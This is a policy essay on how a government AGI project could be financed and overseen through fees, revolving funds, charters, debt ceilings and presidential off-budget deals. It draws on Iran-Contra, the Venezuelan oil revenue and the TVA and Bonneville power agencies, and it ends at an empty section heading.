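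A general law on user charges lets agencies charge for "a service or thing of value", with the aim that such services pay for themselves as far as possible. But an agency must deposit its fees in the Treasury unless another law lets it keep and spend them. Congress passed such a law for immigration application fees, which go into an account that is "available until expended" for immigration services.

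The Patent and Trademark Office is also funded by fees, but Congress controls its spending much more tightly. In 2011 Congress gave the office power to set its own fees for a fixed term. The office may use the money only "to the extent and in the amounts" that appropriations acts provide. Any surplus goes into a reserve fund that only the office can use, and only after an appropriations act releases the money. Before 2011, surplus fees often stayed in the Treasury and in effect helped pay for other things. So an office can cover its costs with fees and still depend on a yearly vote to spend them, because its statute requires an appropriation.

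Congress can also let an agency add its receipts to an existing appropriation. Under a 1938 GAO ruling, the restrictions on that appropriation then apply to the added money too. If Congress forbade the Energy Department to spend its computing appropriation on training models above a certain size, the department could not use sales revenue credited to that appropriation for such training either. If the appropriation lasts one year, the receipts normally expire with it.

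A revolving fund gives an agency much more freedom. The agency pays its earnings into the fund and spends them again on the same business, usually without a time limit. According to Budget Counsel's *Revolving Fund*, the fund is meant to finance an activity on a more "business-like" basis, and the agency may serve the public, other agencies or both. The agency is still not self-financing if its sales don't cover its costs, as with the Energy Department's isotope programme.

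Gift authority is of little use for sales, because a company that pays for model access is not making a gift, but it could help a project that attracted donors. Some agencies can accept gifts for certain purposes, and others cannot accept them at all. As Just Security points out, authority to accept a gift does not always include authority to spend it, and an agency that spends a gift without permission violates the Antideficiency Act.

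Congress can also put the project in a government corporation. During the Depression and the Second World War, the executive set up many corporations, some under state law, and Congress had little control over them. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 stopped officials from creating or acquiring a corporation unless a law specifically allowed it. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008) also covers the Act's budget provisions, financial controls and audit rules.

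Under the Act, a wholly owned corporation generally needs the Treasury to approve the terms on which it borrows from the public. It also prepares a yearly business-type budget, which the president sends to Congress. But if its charter already lets it spend its revenue, it does not have to wait for Congress to approve the budget. The Tennessee Valley Authority spends its electricity revenue this way.

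### The Energy Department sells access to a model

Suppose the Energy Department trained a model and wanted to sell $1 billion of access to it in a year. It would first need legal authority to sell access, since an agency can perform only the functions that a law gives it. It would also have to obey the Purpose Statute, which since 1809 has limited each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it. Money appropriated for scientific research might not cover a service for commercial customers.

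If the department got past these obstacles without a new law on its receipts, it would send the whole $1 billion to the Treasury. With costs like Anthropic's, it would also spend about $150 million of its appropriation on serving customers. Each sale would therefore leave the department with slightly less money, and a popular model could use up its computing budget. The department would gain only a better argument for a larger appropriation the next year.

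The department could not avoid these rules by having customers pay its bills. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, once got a new landlord to pay rent the commission owed to a previous one. GAO treated the payment as government money, even though the commission never received it. The result would probably be the same if a drug company paid for access to the model by settling the department's electricity bill.

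A charter could free the money, but it would need several clauses.

| Clause | What it would let the project do | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to sell model access and set prices | Trade at market prices | Until Congress repealed it |
| An exception to the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, with a named fund | Keep the dollar | Until repeal, if the clause is in permanent law |
| Permission to spend the fund "without further appropriation" and "until expended" | Spend without a yearly vote and carry money over | Until repeal |
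| A list of purposes that includes research and training | Use sales of one model to pay for the next | Until Congress narrowed the list |
| Authority to sign contracts before earning the money to pay for them | Take long leases on data centres | Until repeal, but existing contracts would survive |
| Authority to borrow up to a set limit | Build before it has customers | Until it reached the limit or Congress repealed the clause, but existing debts would survive |

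The clauses would also have to be in permanent law. In November 2005 Congress let the Energy Department use the proceeds of uranium sales to clean up its uranium, "without fiscal year limitation", but put this permission in a one-year appropriations act. GAO would say only that the permission applied "at least for fiscal year 2006". Even under a permanent charter, Congress would keep a yearly vote on the project's spending, as it does with the patent office, if the third clause let the project spend its fund only as appropriations acts provided.

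For a frontier AI project, the power to sign contracts ahead of its earnings may be the most valuable power. The Antideficiency Act prevents an agency from committing future income the way a person does with a 30-year mortgage, and a revolving fund generally cannot count on sales it has yet to make. A project with $17 billion in its fund could not sign anything close to Anthropic's $441 billion in non-cancellable computing contracts unless its charter expressly let it commit money it had not yet earned. If Congress later repealed that clause, the government would still owe the suppliers on contracts already signed.

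### Refusing money and taking it back

A permanent grant of this kind is still an appropriation. Under GAO's test, as Stiff describes it, a law makes an appropriation if it specifically directs payment and designates the funds to use, even if the word "appropriation" never appears. In a 2024 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court likewise held that a law makes an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and a purpose for it. The charter could therefore satisfy the Constitution even if Congress never voted on the project's money again.

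But the project would be much harder to stop. A majority in either chamber, such as 218 members of a full House, could refuse a yearly appropriation. Repealing a permanent fund over a president's veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. The charter could not avoid this by letting one chamber cancel the fund, because the Supreme Court ruled such one-house vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

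In practice the difference is smaller than it looks from these numbers. Congress usually funds many agencies in one bill, so members who want to cut off one project may have to delay a bill they otherwise need. Stopgap laws often keep agencies funded in the meantime.

Opponents can also restrict a permanent fund by attaching a rider to a large spending bill. The rider could cap the project's spending for the year or forbid it to use its revenue for a particular activity, and the president could reject it only by vetoing the whole bill. But a rider needs a majority in both chambers, while a majority in either one is enough to refuse a yearly appropriation. Most riders also expire with the bill, so opponents would have to pass them again the next year.

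Congress could make the project easier to stop by giving its spending power an expiry date. If that power expired after five years, supporters would need both chambers to renew it, and a majority in either could refuse. But if the charter had also let the project sign 20-year leases, Congress would have to choose between renewing the power and paying for the leases out of taxes.

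## How US presidents have controlled money outside appropriations

The rule that agencies must hand their earnings to the Treasury mainly restrains officials who are willing to follow it. A president who wants to control the money can have lawyers look for a way around the rule, and appoints the people who would have to enforce it.

### Iran-Contra

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other intelligence agencies from spending money on the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Ronald Reagan wanted to keep the Contras going, and his National Security Council staff looked for money that Congress had not appropriated. They went first to foreign governments, and Saudi Arabia alone gave $32 million.

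The staff also raised money from the administration's secret missile sales to Iran, which were partly intended to free American hostages in Lebanon. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, who ran the operation from the council, used two private businessmen, Richard Secord and Albert Hakim, as middlemen. In February 1986 Iran paid them about $10 million for 1,000 anti-tank missiles, and they paid the government about $3.7 million. They kept the difference in Swiss accounts they controlled. Congressional investigators traced $16.1 million in profits from the Iranian sales, of which only about $3.8 million went to the Contras.

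North testified that CIA director William Casey wanted to turn the network into a permanent, self-financing body for covert operations. Casey had died two months earlier, so the evidence for this plan is mostly North's word. But the network already had its own aircraft, a ship and an airstrip in Costa Rica. Its defenders argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council and that the profits belonged to Secord and Hakim. The congressional committees replied that the two men had acted for the government, so the profits were public money.

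The scheme came to light without an audit. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured a crewman, and in November a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Justice Department officials then searched North's office and found a memo about sending the profits to the Contras. By the time Attorney General Edwin Meese announced this on 25 November, North had shredded many other documents.

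North lost his job, and his superior, John Poindexter, resigned. An independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, charged 14 people and obtained 11 convictions, some through guilty pleas. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because witnesses might have drawn on testimony the two had given Congress under immunity. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others in 1992. Walsh had also charged North over the diversion itself, but had to drop those counts because the administration would not release classified documents needed for the trial.

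In 1991 Congress required presidents to approve covert operations in writing and to state whether anyone outside the government would help pay for them. That law doesn't cover the arrangements of 2025 and 2026, most of which Trump announced himself.

### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The White House said the Commerce Department was still working out whether this was legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

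In December the administration offered to license more capable chips for a 25% share. It then replaced the share with a 25% import tariff under a 1962 trade law, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. The chips come mostly from Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so an import tariff can raise about as much money as an export tax.

The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the original deal, but it gives the president less control over the money. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, so although the president raised it without a congressional vote on the rate, he cannot spend it until Congress appropriates it. He keeps the power to decide which chips a company may sell, and to whom.

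### Japan's $550 billion

Japan's investment pledge would give the president more control over spending. Japan agreed in 2025 to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. Under the two governments' memorandum that September, a committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends projects and the president chooses among them. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. It may refuse, but the president may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The two countries split the returns equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90%. The memorandum lists AI among the sectors the money may support.

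Trump called Japan's pledge a signing bonus and "our money". Just Security largely accepts that description, and argues that because the administration decides what Japan must fund, the money is "received for the Government" and belongs in the Treasury. The president chooses the projects after signing the agreement, so the money might count as received even under the Justice Department's narrower test. South Korea made a similar commitment of $200 billion in November 2025. That month the Energy Department's chief of staff reportedly said that Japanese money might buy as many as ten nuclear reactors, which the US government would own.

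The Cato Institute, which also objects to the pledge, doubts that the president controls as much as he says. Japan's public finance institutions are to provide the money as loans, guarantees and equity, so there is no account holding $550 billion for him to draw on. Cato regards the deals as political commitments enforced only by the threat of higher tariffs.

That threat weakened in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. The ruling made it easier for Japan to refuse a project, although it did not cover the pledge itself, and presidents can still impose tariffs under other laws, including the one used for the chips.

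### Venezuela's oil money

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Three days later Trump announced that the United States would sell Venezuelan oil and that "that money will be controlled by me". The trading companies Vitol and Trafigura bought the first oil for about $500 million.

On 9 January Trump issued Executive Order 14373, which set up a system for holding Venezuelan oil money in US Treasury accounts. But the first $500 million went to a US-supervised account in Qatar. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate on 28 January that $300 million of it had gone to Venezuela and $200 million was still in Qatar. In February Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that Venezuela had received the rest and that later proceeds would go through the Treasury, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela’s Oil Industry*.

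The need to protect the money from creditors reasonably explains why it went through Qatar. Venezuela owes more than $150 billion, and creditors could try to seize any of its money held in an American bank. The order blocks most of them, but a 2002 law lets people who have won terrorism judgments seize frozen assets despite such an order. Some of these people could argue that Venezuela's state oil company had helped the groups they had sued. Anderson and Zerden (2026), in *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plans for Venezuela's Oil Revenue*, conclude that holding the money in Qatar kept it beyond the reach of American courts while the administration looked for a solution.

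The administration justifies controlling the money without an appropriation by saying it is only a custodian: "It's not our money." Under the order, the money remains Venezuela's property and the Treasury holds it "on behalf of" Venezuela's government. If that is right, the money was never received for the US government, so the Miscellaneous Receipts Act does not apply and Congress has nothing to appropriate. Venezuela sends the State Department a budget request each month, and the Treasury releases money only when the secretary of state tells it to.

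But even a custodian needs legal authority. On the day of Rubio's testimony, Congressman Lloyd Doggett asked in a letter (Doggett's office, 2026) what legislation allowed the Treasury to hold such an account. The order cites only the 1977 emergency law. Anderson and Zerden note that the account does not clearly match any of the trusts that other laws let the Treasury keep. They add that the emergency law lets a president freeze foreign property but generally not take ownership of it outside wartime. The administration therefore seems to need Venezuelan consent to spend the money.

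The nearest precedent for the Venezuelan arrangement is the Development Fund for Iraq, which protected Iraqi oil revenue from creditors after the 2003 invasion. Iraq's central bank controlled the fund's accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, under independent monitors and auditors, and a UN Security Council resolution also protected the money. Speakers at a session for congressional staff, summarised in Brookings' *Managing Venezuela’s Oil Revenue, Sovereign Debt, and Economic Rehabilitation*, pointed out that the Venezuelan arrangement has no such international protection. One speaker also noted Trump's suggestion that Venezuela should repay the United States for the cost of removing Maduro. If the US government kept oil money for that purpose, it could no longer call itself a custodian of that part.

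For most of the year Congress could not tell where the money had gone. In April a State Department witness said the department had authorised about $3 billion in payments but did not know how much was left. By July the Financial Times estimated from shipping data and oil prices that the United States had collected more than $13 billion, while Venezuela's public tracker showed a single transfer of $300 million, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration faces scrutiny over Venezuelan oil revenue* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties asked for better accounts.

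Lee and Goodman (2026), in *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*, reported on a review by the accounting firm KPMG that the State Department released on 12 November. It put receipts through September at $12.26 billion and found that almost 99% had gone back to Venezuela, leaving $168.6 million. Most of the money reached people and businesses through currency sales by Venezuelan banks. About $133 million was spent directly on the Venezuelan government's needs, including dialysis equipment and $5 million for a Miami law firm. The report hid the names of the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold, and did not identify who ultimately received the money.

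On these figures, the president has not built up a large reserve for his own programmes. But he has decided, without asking Congress, when a foreign government may use its main source of income and for what, which is a great deal of power even if the account balance stays small.

### Shares with and without an appropriation

The government's purchase of about a tenth of Intel in August 2025 raises a different legal problem, because Congress had appropriated the money and set its amount and general purpose. The administration used grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received under a 2022 law supporting chip factories, along with money from a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. The Cato Institute asks whether laws written for grants also allow the government to buy shares, and whether any dividends or sale proceeds would have to go to the Treasury. The administration could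 not repeat such purchases indefinitely, because each one uses up money that Congress would have to replace.

A stake that costs nothing has no such limit. In August 2026 Trump announced that the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital would take a 35% stake in North American Blue Energy Partners, an oil company owned by the Venezuelan businessman Alejandro Betancourt. Venezuela gave the company rights to 17 oil fields, and the company promised to invest $100 billion. The US government can veto its directors and buy a fifth of its oil at cost. The White House said the arrangement came "at zero cost" to the United States (Binkley, 2026, *Days after Trump announces Venezuela oil deal*).

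Mueller (2026) reported in *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power* that Congress had already told the Pentagon office it lacked the authority to seek shares in private companies. On 21 September, Mueller (2026) described in *‘This pushes the boundaries’* how the White House had helped write a legal opinion justifying the Pentagon's stakes in more than half a dozen companies. In October, senior Democratic senators challenged the legality of the proposed Venezuela oil stake, according to The News International's *Top US Senate Democrats challenge legality of Pentagon’s proposed Venezuela oil stake* (2026).

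These shares would belong to the United States, and the administration cannot say that it holds them for Venezuela. A dividend would therefore be ordinary government money and would normally go to the Treasury. But the company could pay no dividend and reinvest its profits for decades under directors acceptable to the White House, which would leave Congress nothing to appropriate.

The agreement may also outlast the president who made it. Brown, Davis and Rotella (2026) reviewed the unpublished text for *The Secret Terms of Trump’s Venezuelan Oil Deal* and found that its terms are meant to stop future presidents from changing or dismantling the venture. The agreement's length is unclear. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The US-Venezuela Oil Deal Might De-Risk Oil Company NABEP but Not Venezuela*, the White House describes a 100-year lease, while Venezuela's government describes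 a 25-year agreement.

### Why enforcement is weak

Few people can show the legal injury needed to sue. Taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends money. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that members of Congress could not sue over a law that they said had weakened their votes on spending. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House sue over money that Trump had moved to a border wall, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2021, after a new president had stopped the construction.

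Those who pay usually have the strongest claim to have been injured, but they have the least reason to sue because they want something in return. Nvidia and AMD could have objected to giving up 15% of their Chinese revenue, but they wanted the export licences, just as Japan wanted lower tariffs.

The GAO can declare an arrangement unlawful but cannot stop it. The Impoundment Control Act lets it sue when a president withholds appropriated money, but no similar law lets it sue when a president spends money without an appropriation. It can also sue for records, but a judge dismissed its 2002 suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and the GAO did not appeal.

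The Justice Department is responsible for criminal enforcement and also tells officials what the law allows. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge someone for following their own department's advice. That advice may also stay secret. When Qatar offered Trump a jet worth about $400 million, the department approved the transfer, and the administration refused to release the reasoning, according to Just Security. In the Iran-Contra case, a panel of judges appointed Walsh under a law that let him investigate without taking orders from the attorney general. That law expired in 1999, and the attorney general now appoints any special counsel and can dismiss them for cause.

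Congress has stronger tools. It can subpoena documents, refuse to confirm nominees or attach conditions to the budgets of the departments involved. Mattler (2026), in *How Will Congress and the Public Learn the Details*, argues that Congress could force the administration to disclose the NABEP terms. But these tools usually require a majority, and the members who most want to use them are often in the minority. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Escalates Investigation into Trump Administration Venezuelan Oil Management* (2026) announced a minority-led inquiry in August, when Republicans controlled the House.

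Banks have done more than any court to slow the Venezuelan payments. *Venezuela Oil Fund Transfers Raise Bank AML Concerns, NYT Says* (Kurunç, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Citibank and Erebor, a digital bank, refused some transfers because they feared the recipients might be shell companies. Some of the recipients had no boards or operating history. The Treasury denied asking for transfers to shell companies and said it had never told banks to ignore their concerns. The banks were protecting themselves under money-laundering law, which is unrelated to Congress's control of spending, so they would have had no similar reason to refuse a well-documented payment that Congress had never approved.

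### If the president controlled a project's sales

Suppose a foreign government offered a state AGI project $10 billion for model access. A president who controlled the contract could ask the buyer to invest the money in data centres for the project to use, instead of paying it to the Treasury. The project would get its computers without an appropriation. GAO would probably object, as it did to the Energy Department's uranium deals, but the buyer would have its access and no reason to sue.

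A president could get further by keeping the sales in a private company, as in the NABEP deal. The company would sell model access, keep the revenue and spend it on the next model. The government would receive shares and a veto over directors in return for licences, government data or a promise of federal contracts. The $68 billion in sales from the earlier example would then never become government money. If the government already owned the model, the president would need a law allowing the company to use it, because the Constitution gives Congress control over federal property. The president would not need that law if the company had built the model itself.

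Control over contracts would also give the president power, even without receiving any money. The president could offer access to allies and refuse it to others, or let one company buy the best model months before its rivals. Customers would learn that their access depended on staying in the president's favour. This risk would be lower if the project sold to thousands of customers at published prices than if it negotiated a few large contracts.

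These precedents do not show that a president could finance a whole frontier project. The Iran-Contra profits were tiny by comparison, and nearly all the recorded Venezuelan money went back to Venezuela. A project that needed $31 billion or more a year in outside funding would have to persuade lenders and suppliers that its contracts would survive a lawsuit or a new president. Many would want an act of Congress before committing for 20 years. A president would have much less persuading to do if investors were already willing and the company already earned most of what it spent.

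Congress could make such deals harder in advance. Just Security proposes requiring agencies to give congressional committees and GAO at least 45 days' notice of large gifts and payments to third parties, and making knowing violations of the Miscellaneous Receipts Act a crime. For an AGI project, the notice would also have to cover sales contracts and share agreements, including any promises of computing instead of cash. Congress could also give competing AI companies an express right to challenge those contracts. Competitors could cite lost sales as an injury, which taxpayers cannot do, and would have a reason to want the challenge to succeed, which the project's customers would lack.

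## Two federal power agencies that live on their own sales

Congress has allowed two large federal electricity suppliers to fund themselves from their sales. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplies about 10 million people in Tennessee and parts of six neighbouring states, and the Bonneville Power Administration sells electricity from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest. Both spend billions on equipment years before it brings in revenue, as an AGI project would. The statutes that allow this also set limits, which have applied to both agencies for about half a century or more.

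### Why TVA wanted to leave the budget

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods on the Tennessee River, improve navigation and generate electricity, and it paid for the dams with appropriations. By the late 1940s TVA had used most of the good dam sites. Demand kept rising, partly because of the government's uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and Paducah, which would soon take about half of TVA's electricity. TVA wanted to build coal-fired steam plants. Private power companies objected strongly, because steam plants only produce electricity and don't control floods. In 1948 a Republican Congress refused to fund a steam plant at New Johnsonville, Tennessee. The Democrats won that year's elections, and the next Congress funded the plant.

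President Dwight Eisenhower, who once cited TVA as an example of "creeping socialism", left another plant, near Memphis, out of his budget. In 1954 his administration instead arranged for the Atomic Energy Commission to buy electricity from a private plant across the Mississippi in Arkansas. The electricity would enter TVA's grid to replace what TVA sent to the commission. The deal became known as the Dixon-Yates contract, after the heads of the two power companies behind it. TVA's supporters saw it as a way to bring private power into TVA's territory. Senators then learned that a banker had advised the White House budget office on the contract while his firm was preparing to help finance the plant. Memphis decided to build its own plant, and Eisenhower cancelled the contract in 1955.

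By then Eisenhower and TVA both wanted the agency's power business off the budget. Eisenhower wanted to stop spending tax money on it, and TVA's managers wanted to build plants without a political fight over each one. Congress took another four years to settle the terms.

### What the 1959 amendment gave and withheld

The settlement, Congress's *Public Law 86-137* (1959), let TVA sell revenue bonds, which a borrower repays only from its own income. TVA may pledge whatever power revenue remains after running costs and payments to states and counties in place of taxes. The bonds can last up to 50 years, and the United States does not guarantee them. TVA's own board sets its electricity rates without needing approval from any state or federal regulator. The rates must cover all of TVA's costs, including debt, but stay "as low as are feasible".

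The law also protected TVA from the executive. The White House budget office normally controls how fast agencies spend by releasing their money in instalments, a process called apportionment, but the law exempted TVA's power revenue and bond proceeds. The Treasury secretary can object only to the timing of a bond sale and the maximum interest rate. If the secretary does not approve a sale within seven working days, TVA can require the Treasury to lend it the money, up to $150 million, for up to a year. After eight months without agreement, TVA no longer needs the secretary's approval to sell enough bonds to repay the loan.

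In return, Congress imposed three main limits. TVA could have no more than $750 million of bonds outstanding. It had to pay the Treasury a yearly return on the appropriations that had built its power system, and to repay $1 billion of them in instalments, which it finished doing in 2014. It could sell power only in the area it served in July 1957 and up to five miles beyond, and that extension could not exceed 2,000 square miles in total or reach into a new state.

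This area limit, which the industry calls the "fence", mainly protected neighbouring power companies. Private AI developers would have the same reason to ask Congress to keep a state project away from their customers. TVA could prosper behind its fence because it had almost no competition inside it. An AGI project behind a similar fence would probably never reach the $175 billion or more in yearly sales it would need to pay for its computers.

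The 1959 law originally contained a further check. TVA had to put its construction programme before Congress for 90 days before starting most new power plants, and the two chambers could change the programme by a joint vote without the president's signature. Eisenhower objected that this let Congress direct an executive agency without him. He signed the law on 6 August after congressional leaders promised to remove the clause, and Congress removed it eight days later. TVA could then start a power plant without first showing Congress the plan. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes would have invalidated the joint vote anyway, but Congress could have kept the 90-day wait.

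### The debt ceiling and the reactors

TVA still had to return to Congress when it neared its debt ceiling. Congress raised the ceiling to $1.75 billion in 1966, $5 billion in 1970, $15 billion in 1975 and $30 billion in 1979. TVA had proposed the 1975 increase, according to a Treasury letter held by the Ford Library (1975). The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-139* (1975) granted it, largely by replacing one figure with another.

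Most of the new borrowing was for nuclear power. From 1966 TVA planned 17 reactors at seven sites, one of the largest nuclear programmes in the country. Its forecasters expected demand to keep growing as it had since the war, but after the 1973 oil crisis prices rose and growth slowed sharply. Construction also became slower and more expensive as safety rules tightened. TVA cancelled eight of the reactors between 1982 and 1984. In 1985 it shut all five of its working reactors because of safety problems, and in 1988 it stopped building two others. It completed seven of the 17, the last in 2016.

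Congress had approved the borrowing for this programme in 1975 and 1979 without having to approve any individual reactor. Members who doubted TVA's demand forecasts could vote only on the total, which was so large that TVA did not have to return to Congress when the forecasts proved wrong. Under yearly appropriations, Congress would have had several chances to stop the later plants. It might not have taken them, since it funded many poor projects in those years, but TVA's managers would have had to defend their forecasts regularly.

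TVA's customers paid for the mistake. In the mid-1990s, interest took about a third of TVA's revenue, and some of the debt was for plants that had never produced electricity. TVA owed about $25.2 billion in 2008, a little over $2.5 billion less than in 1997, according to Electricity Forum's *TVA may face debt cap*. Two former chairmen were already warning that new reactors would force TVA to ask for a higher debt ceiling.

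TVA also raised money in ways that did not count towards its debt ceiling. In 2003 the city utility in Memphis paid it $1.5 billion in advance for electricity that TVA would deliver over 15 years. This worked much like a loan, since TVA got the money at once and repaid it in electricity over many years. An AGI project under a debt ceiling could do the same by selling several years of model access in advance, so a useful ceiling would have to count such prepayments and long leases as debt.

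Congress has not changed TVA's $30 billion debt limit since 1979, although inflation has removed roughly three quarters of its value. EconoTimes' *TVA Posts 56% Net Income Gain as Fiscal 2026 Revenue Climbs 4%* (2026) reports that TVA took in a record $14.218 billion in the year to September 2026 and expects to spend $4.205 billion on capital projects the following year. TVA ended the year owing $24 billion, $1 billion less than it had projected, but it is still pressing Congress for a much higher limit before the new Congress meets in January. Writing for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a campaign group, Shober argues in *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit* that TVA has no need to rush.

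In *More guardrails for TVA before it gets to spend more money!* (2026), the campaign group Appalachian Voices accepts that TVA needs a higher ceiling, but asks Congress first to pass the TVA Transparency Act. The act would open the board's committee meetings to the public. Those committees discuss the main questions and draft resolutions before the full board votes. Supporters argued for the bill in a House debate in June 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025), but Congress had not passed it by November 2026. Congress can insist on such conditions when TVA needs a higher ceiling, but the question of raising it has come up only once in 47 years.

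A frontier AI project would reach such a ceiling much sooner. In the middle case of the earlier example, it needed $53 billion a year in outside funding, so a $30 billion ceiling would last less than seven months. A legislature could keep close control of the project by raising the ceiling in small steps. It would lose that control if it raised the ceiling sixfold in four years, as Congress did for TVA.

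Congress has other ways to control TVA, and has sometimes used them. In December 2004 it replaced TVA's three full-time directors with a nine-member part-time board and required TVA to file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as private companies do. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* (2008) trace the board changes to Public Law 108-447, a spending bill for the whole government. TVA had stopped receiving appropriations in 1999, even for flood control and navigation, so Congress could not pressure it by withholding funds. Congress instead rewrote TVA's charter through a bill that the president could not easily veto because it funded so many other agencies.

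### Bonneville's fund

Congress created Bonneville in 1937 to sell electricity from dams that other federal agencies build and run. Bonneville also owns about three quarters of the Northwest's high-voltage transmission lines. Until 1974 it paid its receipts into the Treasury and depended on appropriations, which made it hard to plan lines that took years to build. That year, the Federal Columbia River Transmission System Act gave it a revolving fund, from which it can spend its receipts without a further appropriation.

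Congress kept more control over this fund than over TVA's revenue. Bonneville must include its planned spending in a yearly budget that goes to Congress, and appropriations acts can set specific directions or limits for the fund. But if Congress does nothing, Bonneville can keep spending. Bonneville also stayed inside an ordinary department, the Energy Department since 1977.

Bonneville borrows by selling bonds to the Treasury. Congress first capped this borrowing at $1.25 billion and has raised the cap five times. The 2021 infrastructure law raised it by $10 billion to $17.7 billion, although Bonneville cannot use the full amount until fiscal 2028. Because the Treasury is the lender, Congress can learn the terms of every loan and does not have to satisfy private investors before changing the rules. TVA sells its bonds to the public, and its promises to the buyers can restrict what Congress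 does later.

Bonneville also has less freedom over prices. It sets its rates after formal hearings, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then checks that they will bring in enough to cover its costs and repay the federal investment. The commission does not check whether the costs were sensible, so Bonneville could waste money, raise its rates to pay for it, and still have the rates approved. The review therefore protects the Treasury as a creditor much better than it protects households that buy the electricity.

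### The Washington reactors

In the late 1960s Bonneville's planners expected demand to outgrow the dams. Bonneville had no authority to build reactors, so it used an arrangement called net billing to back plants that local public utilities would build through a joint agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System. If a town's utility owed Bonneville $10 million for electricity and owed the Supply System $2 million for its share of a reactor, it would pay the Supply System $2 million and Bonneville only $8 million. Bonneville had to recover the missing $2 million by raising rates for all its customers, whether or not the reactor ever worked.

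Bonneville needed no appropriation for this, because on paper it was collecting less money rather than spending more. It signed the agreements in the early 1970s, before it had its own fund. Although it still depended on yearly appropriations, it was able to commit its customers to billions of dollars of future payments. Congressional committees knew of the plan and did not stop it. A state AGI project could make a similar commitment by offering customers discounts on model access if they paid a data centre's owner. A limit on the project's spending would not apply to these discounts, because they would reduce its revenue instead of adding to its spending.

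Net billing covered two reactors and most of a third, but it could not cover the fourth and fifth, partly because Bonneville could not give a utility credits worth more than that utility's electricity bill. In 1976 Bonneville warned its customers that it might not be able to meet the growth in their demand after 1983. Soon afterwards, 88 utilities signed contracts to pay for the fourth and fifth reactors even if they never ran.

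The estimated cost of all five reactors rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion, while demand growth slowed as it had in Tennessee. The Supply System abandoned the fourth and fifth reactors in January 1982. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts. The next month the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal bond default in American history at the time.

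Investors who held those bonds lost much of their money. Holders of bonds for the first three reactors received every payment, because Bonneville's customers had to cover them. Only one of the three reactors has produced electricity. Bonneville raised its wholesale rates several times over between 1979 and 1984, largely to pay for the programme. Decades later, Bonneville was still repaying debt from the unfinished reactors.

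Congress acted in 1980, when most of the commitments already existed. The Northwest Power Act created a council appointed by four states to plan the region's electricity supply. If Bonneville wants to buy the output of a large new plant that does not fit the council's plan, Congress must now specifically authorise the spending. This is close to the project-by-project control over TVA that Congress gave up in 1959. A similar rule might let an AGI project pay for routine computing from its sales, but require a law before it could commit to an exceptionally large data centre or training run.

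### Good service and thin oversight

TVA and Bonneville have succeeded more than they have failed. Both have sold electricity below the national average price for most of their histories. TVA reports that it has delivered power with 99.999% reliability since 2000. Bonneville has made its yearly payment to the Treasury in full and on time since 1984, despite droughts that reduce the dams' output. Both also supplied wartime and Cold War industries whose needs changed faster than Congress could have voted for new equipment. During the long government shutdown of autumn 2025, when many federal employees stayed home because Congress had not funded their agencies, Bonneville kept working normally on its own revenue.

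Private power companies also made expensive mistakes with nuclear plants in the 1970s, and several came close to bankruptcy, so TVA's freedom from appropriations doesn't fully explain its cancelled reactors. But private companies had to justify their rates to state regulators, who sometimes refused to let them charge customers for abandoned plants, leaving shareholders with the loss. TVA has no shareholders, and its board could pass the cost on to customers without anyone else's approval.

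TVA's board still has that power. It raised its base wholesale rate by 5.25% in October 2024. The increase and higher sales together added $690 million to revenue the following year, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority’s Payments in Lieu of Taxes* (2026), a report by the Tennessee state agency TACIR. Local power companies can object, but most have signed long contracts and have little chance of buying elsewhere. Buyers of model access would be in much the same position if the government gave its project a monopoly.

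Weak outside review has affected safety as well as prices. In December 2008 a storage pond at TVA's Kingston coal plant collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry onto nearby land and into a river. TVA's inspector general later found that managers had known about warning signs for years. The clean-up cost more than $1 billion, which TVA again recovered from its customers.

Critics also say that large customers have too much influence. In August 2026 TVA's board approved a long-term energy plan that relies on more gas plants, partly to serve data centres. Barnes (2026) argues in *Years in the making, TVA’s long-term energy plan misses the mark* that politicians and industry shaped the plan more than household customers did. TVA (2026) described the board's decisions that day as protecting consumers. The board did put data centres into a separate rate class, which could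 make them pay more of the cost of new plants. Barnes works for Appalachian Voices and TVA was promoting its own decisions, so neither account settles who gained most.

### Presidents, directors and staff

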